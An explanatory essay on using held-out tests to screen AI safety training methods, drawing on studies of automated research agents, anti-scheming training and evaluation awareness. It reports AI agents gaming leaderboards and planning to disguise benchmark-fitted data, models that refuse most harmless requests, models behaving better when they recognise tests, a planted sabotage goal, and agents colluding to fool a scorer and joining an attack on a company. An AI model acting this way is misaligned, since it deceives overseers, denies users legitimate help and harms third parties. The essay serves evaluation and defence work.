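Some methods scored well in an even simpler way, by making the model refuse more. A separate check rejected methods whose models refused too many harmless requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required 58%. On HarmBench, one of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap and the accepted ones 28.6%. Without the check, the leaderboard would have favoured models that were safe mainly because they refused so many requests, including harmless ones.

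These results also suggest that tests can be useful even when the proposer can foresee them. In the main runs the agents knew the names of all the benchmarks, yet their methods carried over to new ones, probably because the benchmarks were varied. The jailbreak set, for example, disguised harmful requests as role-play, reworded them, and used strings of text designed to defeat safety training. A score optimiser that has to pass several different tests may find it easier to repair the behaviour than to fit each test separately, and then q is well below 1 even though no test is secret. Varied tests do much less against a scheming proposer, which can look for a flaw that none of them covers.

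### Keeping the best of many tries

Suppose a bad method has a 5% chance of passing a battery of tests by luck. If a proposer makes 30 independent attempts and submits the one that scores best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With 150 attempts, it is over 99.9%. Real variants resemble one another, so the chance is lower in practice, but it still rises with the number of attempts. This can happen even if the proposer is honest and knows nothing about the tests except its scores.

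Luck also inflates the winning score. The benchmarks in the AAR study averaged about 200 questions. If 150 methods all produced models with a true accuracy of 50% on such a benchmark, sampling error alone would make the best one look about nine points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare their agents with people. They collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, but each agent result was the best of roughly 150, while each human idea had a single attempt and could not be revised after scoring.

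The agents worked out on their own that noise could help them. One of the agents that resubmitted an unchanged model described the exercise as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Chen and colleagues tested how well leaderboard rank predicts audit results. They took four methods from different ranks for two of the failures and gave each method 100 Petri audits, where a lower score means safer behavior. They had ranked only methods that improved every scored benchmark and passed the ability tests.

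| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winners did little better than the median methods, and on deception the winner did slightly worse, though the difference is within the margin of error. Most of the search beyond the halfway mark seems to have improved the leaderboard score without making the models much safer.

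Chen and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish. After a certain point, there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks. Small models with 30 minutes of training may already be about as safe as they can get. Or the returns may be steady but too slow to detect with four methods per failure. Only the first explanation would mean that the later methods were fitting the tests. Still, rank alone gives a tester no reason to prefer the top method to a median one.

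The deception method at the bottom of the ranking is more worrying. It slightly improved the model's results on every scored honesty benchmark, yet the audit found the model more deceptive than it had been with no training. This is a small but concrete case of a harmful method that would pass any set of tests requiring only improvement.

A long search also tends to end with a method that only just passes the tests. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and used a Petri audit of ten kinds of harm as the score. Among other checks, they rejected any method whose model refused harmless requests statistically significantly more often than the untrained model. In both searches the winner was almost exactly at that limit. In the smaller model's search, 69 of the 73 rejected methods failed this check, and the highest-scoring of them had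 more than twice the winner's score. The two winners caused very few extra refusals, so little harm was done. But the ability tests in the main study let through a larger problem, because they could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Skill at following detailed instructions fell in all ten of the reported models, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them.

Testers can detect selection from the number of attempts, which they can count if their own system does the scoring. But a proposer that experiments privately and submits one method may leave no record of the others. Retesting the winner on new questions from the same benchmark shows how much of its score was luck. It doesn't show whether the method works only on that benchmark, since the prompt-injection winner would presumably have passed such a retest easily.

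### Training data that resembles the tests

Training data can contain the actual test questions, close imitations of them, or examples that share only their format and subject. Including the actual questions is cheating if the proposer does it knowingly, but it can also happen by accident when a public dataset contains benchmark questions. Sharing the format and subject is often unavoidable. For example, training a model not to give in to pushback will probably require conversations with pushback, which a sycophancy test will also contain.

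The best method against deception in the AAR study shows how hard it is to tell whether a method imitates a benchmark. Its write-up starts with how the target model behaves on MASK, a public benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. All three scored deception tests came from MASK, and one asks the model to continue a text. The agent built training examples around questions with added pressure, passages to complete, and passages with planted false statements that the model had to continue truthfully. It took the answers from the target model itself and declared that it had imitated no benchmark.

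This was within the rules, and there is a good case that it was also sound research. The agent paired each false statement with a true one in an identical setting, so that the model would learn to respond to whether a claim was true and not to the presence of added text. A human researcher independently proposed much the same core idea. But the agent built the training data around the situations it expected in the tests. If the model had improved only in those situations, the scores would have looked the same.

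Other agents fitted their methods to the tests even though they knew they should not. One noticed that placing a wrong belief inside a question was exactly what the sycophancy benchmark did, and planned to vary the wording enough to defend it as a generic pattern. Another wanted to present its formatting exercises as generic so that nobody would think they were copied from IFEval, one of the tests of general ability. A proposer can therefore fit a method to the checks for side effects as well as to the tests for the failure the method is meant to repair.

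A proposer has to know or guess what form the tests take. The published papers are enough to learn this for public benchmarks, and the AARs also had a briefing. The proposer doesn't need to have the questions or intend to mislead. If it tries different mixes of data sources and keeps the one with the best score, it will drift towards data that looks like the tests.

Of the four routes, this one leaves the most evidence, since the tester has the training data. A simple text search can find copied questions. Imitations are harder to find, but the tester can rewrite a test to measure the same behaviour with a different format and subject. A large drop in the score suggests that the model learned the form of the test. Some drop is normal even for a good method, so the tester also needs to compare it with the drop for other methods on the rewritten test.

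### Methods that score alike and behave differently

A test battery specifies how a model should behave only in the situations it covers, so many different models can pass it and still behave differently elsewhere. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and called it underspecification. They trained models several times with the same data and procedure, changing only details such as the random starting values. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but could differ markedly when conditions changed.

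Those differences came from an accident of training, but in the AAR study the methods themselves differed, and so did the models. Chen and colleagues reran the search for two failures with one extra rule: an AI judge had to find each method sufficiently surprising before the agent could train with it. On power seeking, the winner under this rule got about the same benchmark score as the winner of the ordinary search but was far safer under Petri. On sycophancy, it beat the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than an untrained model. Each failure had only one search of each kind, so these results aren't evidence for or against unusual methods. They do show that methods with similar benchmark scores can perform very differently under audit, and that an audit can even reverse a benchmark ranking.

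A score optimiser in this position picks arbitrarily among the high-scoring methods. Its pick may work well outside the tests, but that depends on facts that never affected the score. Habit can also narrow the choice. In the AAR study, 98% of the sycophancy methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two answers. If a technique this common had a flaw that the benchmarks missed, nearly every method on the leaderboard would share it, and comparing the leading methods with one another wouldn't reveal it.

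A scheming proposer can deliberately choose a method for its effect on behaviour that the tests leave out. It would need to know, at least roughly, what that behaviour is and how its candidate methods differ there. It could then submit the one with the consequences it wants, and every score it reported would be true. It also would not have to train the alternatives where the tester could see. The AARs already ranked a few candidates in each round before they wrote one up, so part of the selection took place in the agent's reasoning, before any experiment.

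The tester can't detect this kind of choice from the scores. If there is a record of the candidates that the proposer considered, the reasons it gave for dropping the others are worth reading. The tester can also train models with several of the high-scoring methods and look for new situations in which the models behave differently. Such a difference shows that the test battery left some behaviour unconstrained, though it doesn't show which method is bad.

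Even experienced testers with full access to a model can miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Those tests may well catch the same problem next time, but Anthropic wrote them only after it had learned from the failure what to look for.

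### Models that recognise a test

In the routes so far, the proposer or its search fits the method to the tests before the tester runs them. A model can also adjust its behavior during a test if it can tell it is being tested. The proposer then doesn't need to know the questions, so keeping them secret doesn't solve the problem.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI systems, ran into this problem in a stress test published in September 2025. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a short set of written principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. A covert action here means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

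The tests were deliberately unlike the training. Different researchers built them using different methods, and they included 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Serious failures remained but were rare. A method with these results would easily pass most screens.

After training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports an increase from 2.3% to 4.5% of samples for o3, and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. To find out whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about a test, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from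 the models recognising the tests.

Nobody knows how much of the fall in covert action is due to the model's awareness of being tested. The awareness it put into words seems too rare to explain most of the fall. Even if the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of samples where it mentioned a test, that would account for only 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points. The rest could come from a real change in the model or from awareness that it didn't mention.

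OpenAI also tested the trained model on conversations representative of real use of its products, with prompts that might lead a model to claim work it hadn't done. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2% in these conversations, a proportionally much smaller improvement. OpenAI cautions that the two measurements used different methods and aren't directly comparable. It doesn't fully understand the gap, but considers test awareness one possible explanation.

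In another part of the study, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but they still found cases, when they probed further, in which the model broke the principles to pursue it. They had not taught this model to resist the training, as a real schemer might.

A bad method could pass the tests without anyone intending it to. In its stress test, Apollo Research compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples that explicitly mentioned a test rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one. A proposer could deliver a model that behaves better under test than in use simply because it trained the model hard on graded tasks.

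The models of 2025 were not very good at exploiting what they noticed. Apollo Research found that they often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed it correctly. Work from 2026 suggests that models have at least become better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The score represents the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

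These figures describe what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly. Explicit mentions of a test in a model's reasoning give a lower limit. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such mentions were extremely rare in its tests, but describes it as likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without revealing it. How often a particular model notices a test unprompted therefore lies somewhere in a wide range.

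Recognising a test also doesn't determine how a model will behave, and recent findings on its effect conflict. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one group found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, and another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, found instead that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all models.

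The two sets of results may be compatible, because an explicit notice is a much stronger signal than a passing suspicion, and a model may respond only to the notice. The *Value Leakage* result matters more to a tester, since it shows that current models can behave better when they are confident they are being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) adds that reasoning about the test and its grader became more common over successive versions of o3, and from early to late stages of reinforcement learning.

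When a model is often aware that it is being tested, the tests can become uninformative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned evaluation so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results.

A tester can check for this route in several ways. The simplest is to look for mentions of tests in the model's reasoning. In their searches on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method whose model mentioned a test more than the untrained model did. This removes the obvious cases but misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. A better check is to run the same task with and without clues that it is a test and compare the behaviour. The tester can also adjust the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an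 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently under test, then used this kind of adjustment to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access to the model's internals that this requires, but people who screen a training method have it because they trained the model themselves.

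## Building held-out tests the proposer cannot foresee

A proposer can't fit a method to a test it knows nothing about. The method may still pass by luck, or because the hidden test resembles a known one, so a held-out test lowers q, but not to zero. How far q falls depends on what the tester hides, how much the hidden test differs from the known ones, and how long the test stays hidden.

### What to hide

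A tester can hide the test items, the name of the benchmark they come from, the type of failure they test for, or the existence of a further test. Hiding only the items takes the least effort but also gives the least protection, because a proposer that knows the benchmark's name can still learn its format from the published paper and write its own practice questions.

In the AAR study, Chen and colleagues told the agents which benchmarks would be scored, since human researchers normally know which benchmarks they are trying to improve. They withheld only the questions. For each type of failure, they also set aside one benchmark without telling the agents which it was. The agents still knew the type of failure, so an agent working on deception could assume that any hidden test would be about deception.

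The paper is inconsistent about whether the agents knew that a hidden test existed. According to the main text, the briefing never mentions the held-out benchmark, but the briefing template in the appendix includes a note that a benchmark the agent never sees will retest whether its method generalises. The agents probably knew that there was such a test but not which one.

Announcing a hidden test can help if the proposer is honest, because it gives the proposer a reason to aim for a general fix. One of the human researchers who contributed ideas to the study wanted to train the model to answer the same way with or without pressure, and defended this as the property "most likely to survive a hidden benchmark and a different model". But a cheating proposer would also know to look for the test, so a tester who suspects cheating is better off not announcing it.

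### Secret items and secret ideas

The idea behind a held-out test has often been published, even if the tester keeps the questions hidden. The AARs worked from a literature survey that covered the main datasets and benchmarks for each failure, and they could search the web throughout. The hidden jailbreak benchmark, StrongREJECT, and the hidden prompt-injection benchmark, InjecAgent, both date from 2024. An agent trying to guess the hidden benchmarks would have had a fairly short list of candidates, probably including those two.

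Testers run out of ideas for tests much sooner than they run out of questions. With a language model, a tester can write a thousand new sycophancy questions in an afternoon. But the literature contains only a modest number of ways to test for sycophancy, such as having the user push back, state a belief before asking, request feedback on their own work, or build a false assumption into the question. A proposer that covers all of these in training is ready for most hidden tests that a well-read tester would think of.

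Hiding a test idea therefore means finding one the proposer is unlikely to have read, perhaps from an unpublished incident, a user's complaint, or a specialist in another field who has never written about AI. The proposer could still think of it independently.

School testing provides some evidence of how familiarity with a test affects scores. In 1991 the education researcher Daniel Koretz and several colleagues reported on an American school district that had replaced one standardised test with another. Average scores dropped when the new test came in and recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave pupils the old test, for which the schools no longer prepared them, and they did markedly worse than earlier pupils had when it was the official test. Much of the recovery evidently came from skill at the new test rather than a general gain in the subject. This could happen without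 cheating if teachers simply spent their time on what raised scores, and a proposer that gets scores back could do the same.

### How far from the known tests

Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the scored benchmarks but draw its material from a different source. For deception, the scored benchmarks measured whether a model lies under pressure. A test of whether a model lies when instructed to would not have qualified, because Chen and colleagues regard that as a different mechanism, which a fix for lying under pressure might not affect.

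Within those limits, the hidden tests lay at three distances from the scored ones:

| What was new | Failure | Some of the scored tests | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Power seeking | Text-adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |
| Scenarios | Privacy violation | Part of PrivaCI-Bench, on privacy rules | Its questions on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
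| Domain | Hallucination | Answers that must stick to a source document | Checking whether a summary is consistent with its source |
| Domain and format | Prompt injection | Hijacking instructions placed in text | The same kind of attack on an agent that uses tools |

Two of the ten hidden tests changed only the scenarios, six moved to a new domain, and two changed both domain and format.

Held-out tests detect different kinds of overfitting depending on how much they differ from the original benchmark. New scenarios from the same benchmark can expose a method that memorised items or got lucky, but not one that taught the model to behave well only in text-adventure games. A new domain would probably expose that method, but detecting one that depends on the layout of the questions requires a new format.

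Greater distance isn't always better, because good methods also lose some of their effect in unfamiliar situations. Suppose 90% of good methods and 60% of shaped ones pass a nearby hidden test. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a pass raises the chance that a method is good from 50% to 60%. If 80% of good methods and 20% of shaped ones pass a more distant test, the ratio is 4 and a pass raises the chance from 50% to 80%. If only 30% of good methods and 10% of shaped ones pass a still more distant test, the ratio falls to 3, a pass raises the chance only to 75%, and the test rejects 70% of the good methods. Testers seldom know the real pass rates, but they can estimate them roughly by running a candidate test on models from methods they already trust or distrust.

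The same-mechanism rule suits a study of whether repairs generalise, but it is too narrow for a screen, which is meant to detect any misbehaviour the produced model would show in use. A tester should therefore also hide some tests for failures that nobody asked the proposer to repair. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures they measured, but this rule did not protect against failures they did not measure. If a produced model fails one of these additional tests, the tester should run the untrained model on it as well, since the fault may have been there from the start.

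Testers also have to check a hidden test for mistakes themselves, because no outside user will report them. Before Chen and colleagues accepted any benchmark, hidden or not, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the marked answers were correct and that models misbehaved because of the failure being tested, not because they misunderstood the task. They also required each benchmark to differ from others for the same failure in its subject, its scorer, how its makers produced the data, or the kind of interaction. Twenty-five examples is a small sample, but reading them takes only an hour or two, and a tester who skips this step may reject a good method because of a faulty answer key.

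### Tests drawn from real use

A tester can take situations from real user conversations instead of inventing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones.

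The main advantage of simulated conversations is that the tested model has little reason to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It recognised nearly all the transcripts from conventional tests, and keeping a test private made almost no difference. It identified 98.9% and 99.5% of transcripts from two private OpenAI benchmarks, and 99.9% and 100% from two public ones. It mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name.

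The simulations also gave useful forecasts. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the figures from real use. Across the GPT-5 releases they studied, they compared the simulation with an older set of tests made of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half and both approaches made a prediction, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the older tests in 7. The predicted rates were less dependable. For example, GPT-5.4 was about 21 times as likely as predicted to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Overall, the simulation predicted rates no better than assuming that each would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between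 the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can reduce.

A proposer can easily foresee that a developer will test on real conversations, but it gains less from knowing this than from knowing a benchmark. If it fits its method to a representative sample of what users do, the resulting model will behave well in most real use, which is what the developer wanted. But the model may still fail in situations the sample leaves out. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million (the chance is about 10%). A scheming proposer that wanted its flaw to survive testing would tie it to a rare trigger, or to a situation that doesn't yet occur in ordinary use, such as access to a new tool.

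Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on files, networks and other programs. Running an untested model on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. This matters for screening because the failures that testers worry about most, such as sabotage or the misuse of access, mainly concern agents.

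### Tests written after the proposal is frozen

A proposer can't read a test that doesn't exist yet. A tester can therefore ask for the complete proposal, with its code, data and settings, store a copy that nobody can change, and only then write the test.

The AAR study already had most of what this requires. Each agent described its method in a short paper before training, and the system locked that text before any results came in. A monitor approved the exact code, and any later edit required new approval. Chen and colleagues introduced these rules for other reasons, mainly to stop agents from rewriting their rationale to suit the results. But the same rules would let a tester confirm that the method hadn't changed since work on the test began.

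Their Petri audits come close to this kind of test. The auditing model receives a short instruction naming the failure and has to invent a new scenario instead of reusing a familiar template. For jailbreaks, it must wrap a clearly harmful request in a disguise of its own, such as a role-play or a claim of authority. The scenario doesn't exist until the audit starts, so no proposer could have found it. But any proposer that has read about jailbreaks could list the types of disguise.

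A person who reads the frozen proposal can also aim tests at its weak points. With the winning deception method, for example, the tester could look for lies in situations unlike the method's training data, such as the model's report on a long task it had partly failed. If the method had only taught the model to recognise the training situations, this test would have a good chance of revealing that.

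A tester who writes a test with a particular method in mind can bias the result, either by adding difficulties until a method they dislike fails or by stopping early for one they like. To guard against this, the tester should set the passing mark before running anything and give the same test to the untrained model and to a few models trained with other methods. Writing the test also takes time, and rushing makes errors more likely. Chen and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, a tool they have not yet built that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that models find hard to recognise.

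### Keeping the test out of reach

Chen and colleagues kept the held-out data under a separate user account. Only the scoring program could read it, and file permissions blocked the agents' account. An agent could submit a trained model for scoring but received only aggregate scores. It couldn't submit a list of answers, which would have been easier to fake than a model. The scoring program also rejected any method whose code the monitor hadn't approved.

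This arrangement has the great advantage of not relying on the agent's good behaviour. However, the permissions must be correct, and the agent must have no way round them. The study wasn't a hard test of these conditions, because its agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together on ways to fool the scorer.

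A tester should protect the scoring code, grading instructions and logs as carefully as the questions. A proposer that knows what a grader looks for can tailor a method to score well without seeing any of the questions. It is also safer to run the final test on separate machines that the proposer has no connection to, with a person transferring the model by hand. This is less convenient, but testers rarely run the final test, so the delay matters little.

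### Who may see the results, and what they may do with them

The AARs never received their scores on the hidden benchmarks, but the researchers used those scores to decide which method to audit and try on larger models. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on the leaderboard and picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore served as a validation set for that choice, meaning data for choosing between candidates, and that Petri, which played no part in the choice, became the real test.

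The loss from a single choice like this is usually small. If five equally good methods each produced a model that got half the answers right on a 200-question benchmark, the top scorer would look about four percentage points better than it was. The study's main claim about the hidden benchmarks avoids this bias because it concerns whichever method topped the leaderboard before anyone looked at the hidden scores. But a tester who uses the hidden scores to pick a winner, then quotes the winner's score as independent evidence, will overstate how good the method is.

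It helps to write down beforehand which decisions each result may influence. If a held-out result will be used only to accept or reject a method, it can go to the people who make that decision and to nobody who advises the proposer. A remark such as "it did badly on the medical questions" reveals the test's domain. Even a bare rejection gives the proposer some information, though far less than a score.

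### Selecting with a test and training against it

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that using a test to choose among finished models differs in kind from training against the test, and is not just a milder form of it. He imagines developers with a list of training ideas, 90% of which would produce a misaligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because for every misaligned model that fails there is a very similar misaligned model that passes.

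If the developers penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test, MacDermott thinks the resulting model will pass, but its chance of being aligned will probably stay at 10%. Misalignment that the test would have detected becomes undetectable. He treats this as a judgement rather than a proof, since nobody can be sure which path the training would take.

Now suppose the developers save the test for the end, discard any model that fails, and start again with another random idea from the list. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, a result that follows from the setup without any guess about training. The developers would need five or six attempts on average, but the chance that they end up with an aligned model would rise from 10% to 50%.

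MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the phrase, and the first passer-by uses ChatGPT to translate it. Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

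A screen whose proposer knows the tests resembles Bob's poster. MacDermott's 50% depends on nobody having written the list of ideas with the test in mind. If the proposer knows the test when it writes the list, most of the misaligned models that come from the list may pass, and discarding the failures would then achieve little. His argument is a reason to keep a test hidden from whoever writes the proposals, as well as out of the training.

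One reader objected that the ideas on a real list would tend to succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do, so the average is still 10%. Developers who keep trying until a model passes will get a pass in either case. If 20% of the ideas work, 69% of the models that pass are aligned; otherwise none are. The overall chance that a passing model is aligned is then about 35%, not 50%. Many failures before the first pass should make the developers suspect that none of the ideas work.

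MacDermott accepts that the real numbers may be much less favourable than his. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. He adds that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. With these figures, though, a model would have to pass seven such detectors before the chance exceeded half, and the detectors' errors would have to be independent. That may not be true of tests devised by the same small research community.

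Real developers also use earlier scores to choose their next idea, as the AARs did with their leaderboard, which puts them somewhere between MacDermott's two cases of random drawing and training. He expects this to be closer to random drawing, and points out that in ordinary machine learning, overfitting to a validation set happens but is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. The AAR searches on a single benchmark are a reason for caution, since choosing methods by score was enough to produce a repair that barely worked anywhere else. The study's hidden benchmarks were protected because no agent ever got a score from them.

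### Whether alignment needs a held-out set

In ordinary machine learning, practitioners generally don't trust a model based only on its performance on the training data. Some researchers doubt that alignment has to follow this rule as strictly.

People who object to held-out tests mainly worry that a good test of alignment is also good training material. If developers reserve the most serious situations for testing, the model gets no training on them and has to extrapolate from milder ones. Parents don't usually avoid teaching a child about some situations so that they can test the child on them later. Training against several strong and varied signals at once might produce good behaviour more often than concealment, because a model concealing bad behaviour would have to avoid detection by all of them.

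Other researchers ask how anyone would know that training against detectors had worked. If developers have trained against every detector they have, a model that behaves well and one that has learned to hide its misbehaviour will look the same on all of them. The developers would have to rely on an argument about the training, with no measurement left to check it.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, questions the sharp division between training on a signal and keeping it in reserve for testing. Many signals correlate with alignment, and ordinary training objectives already contain many of them, so no developer starts from a model untouched by them. On this view, some signals are better used in training and others better kept in reserve, and the choice also affects the cost of retraining. A reader of MacDermott's post made the related point that measures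 that make a pass more trustworthy often make passes rarer, and each failure means paying for another training run.

Someone screening methods has more reason to hold tests in reserve than a developer who only wants the best model. The screen is meant to distinguish good methods from ones shaped to pass its tests, which it can't do if every test has already shaped the method. A workable division is to let the proposer train on some signals, use others to compare methods, and keep the best signals for a final check, where failure leads to rejection rather than another round of adjustment.

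How much researchers need to hold in reserve depends on how closely the signals are related, which they could partly measure by training a model with known misbehaviour against one detector. They would then check how much the misbehaviour declined and how well the other detectors still found what was left. If the other detectors had become much worse at finding it, they would be poor held-out tests for any method that trains against the first, even if the proposer had never heard of them.

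### When to retire a held-out test

A test should no longer count as held-out once the proposer could have learned about it, even without proof that it did. The proposer could learn about it through returned scores, a careless remark, a break-in or publication. A test also stops being held-out once the tester has used its results to choose between methods, though it may still work for methods from an unrelated source.

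Publishing a hidden test can spoil it for later studies more than researchers intend. Chen and colleagues have named the hidden benchmark for each of the ten failures and released the benchmarks and their code. This was good scientific practice, but anyone who repeats the study with agents that can search the web will need ten different hidden tests. A proposer trained on more recent text may know the old ones even without searching. A developer who describes a private test in detail in a report on a new model creates the same problem, because the idea becomes public even if the test items stay private.

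A retired test is still useful as a known test, and it can also show how much knowing a test raises scores. A tester can give the produced model a retired test and a new one on which untrained models score about equally well. If the produced model does far better on the retired test, the proposer probably benefited from knowing it, much as the schools in Koretz's district had adapted to the test they were using.

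Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging a test. Chen and colleagues listed their benchmarks, so readers can see that the hidden power-seeking test came from the same collection of games as part of the scored set, and can give that result less weight. If a developer announces only that its model passed a secret test, outsiders can't spot such a weakness or rule out that the developer picked the test after seeing the results.

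A developer can reduce this drawback by letting an outside evaluator inspect the test in confidence. Before the proposal arrives, the developer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. When the developer retires the test, it releases the file so that outsiders can check both the fingerprint and the quality of the questions.

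That doesn't work for private conversations, which a developer can't release. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent OpenAI data. Outsiders can therefore roughly check a developer's figures for ordinary chat, but nobody has yet shown that public data allows such a check for agents.

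## Limiting what repeated scores give away

If a tester returns scores on a hidden test, the proposer learns a little about the questions from each score, and after enough of them it can raise its result without improving its method. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

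How fast a test leaks information depends on how the proposer uses the scores. It leaks most slowly when the proposer only submits many methods and keeps the one that scores best.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a proposer submits k methods that are all equally good. Each score differs from the true value by a sampling error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score exceeds the true value by at most about

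σ × √(2 ln k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a test with n questions and a true accuracy of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200 questions and an accuracy of 70%, σ is about 0.032. For 150 tries, √(2 ln 150) is about 3.2, so luck can add up to about 0.10, and a 70% method can look like an 80% one.

The limit on how much luck can add to a score grows slowly with the number of tries. With 200 questions, going from 150 tries to 10,000 raises the limit from 10 points to only 14. With 150 tries, using 800 questions instead of 200 cuts it from 10 points to 5. A tester who knows how many methods the proposer tried can use the formula to allow for luck.

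The formula assumes that the proposer could have written all k methods before it saw any scores. If the proposer uses each score to design the next method, the score can rise much further.

### When each try depends on the last score

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. The test is a list of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The attacker submits lists of random answers, discards those that score below half, and takes a majority vote among the remaining lists on each question. Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

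Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability 2/3, combining k random lists of answers to n questions beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n). With 200 questions and 150 random lists, the best single list would score about 59% and the combined list about 68%. With 600 lists, the scores would be about 61% and 83%. The attacker still knows nothing about the subject and would get only half of any new questions right.

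The proof requires the reported scores to be accurate to within 1/√n, which is about seven points for 200 questions, so rounding scores to the nearest five points does not rule out the attack.

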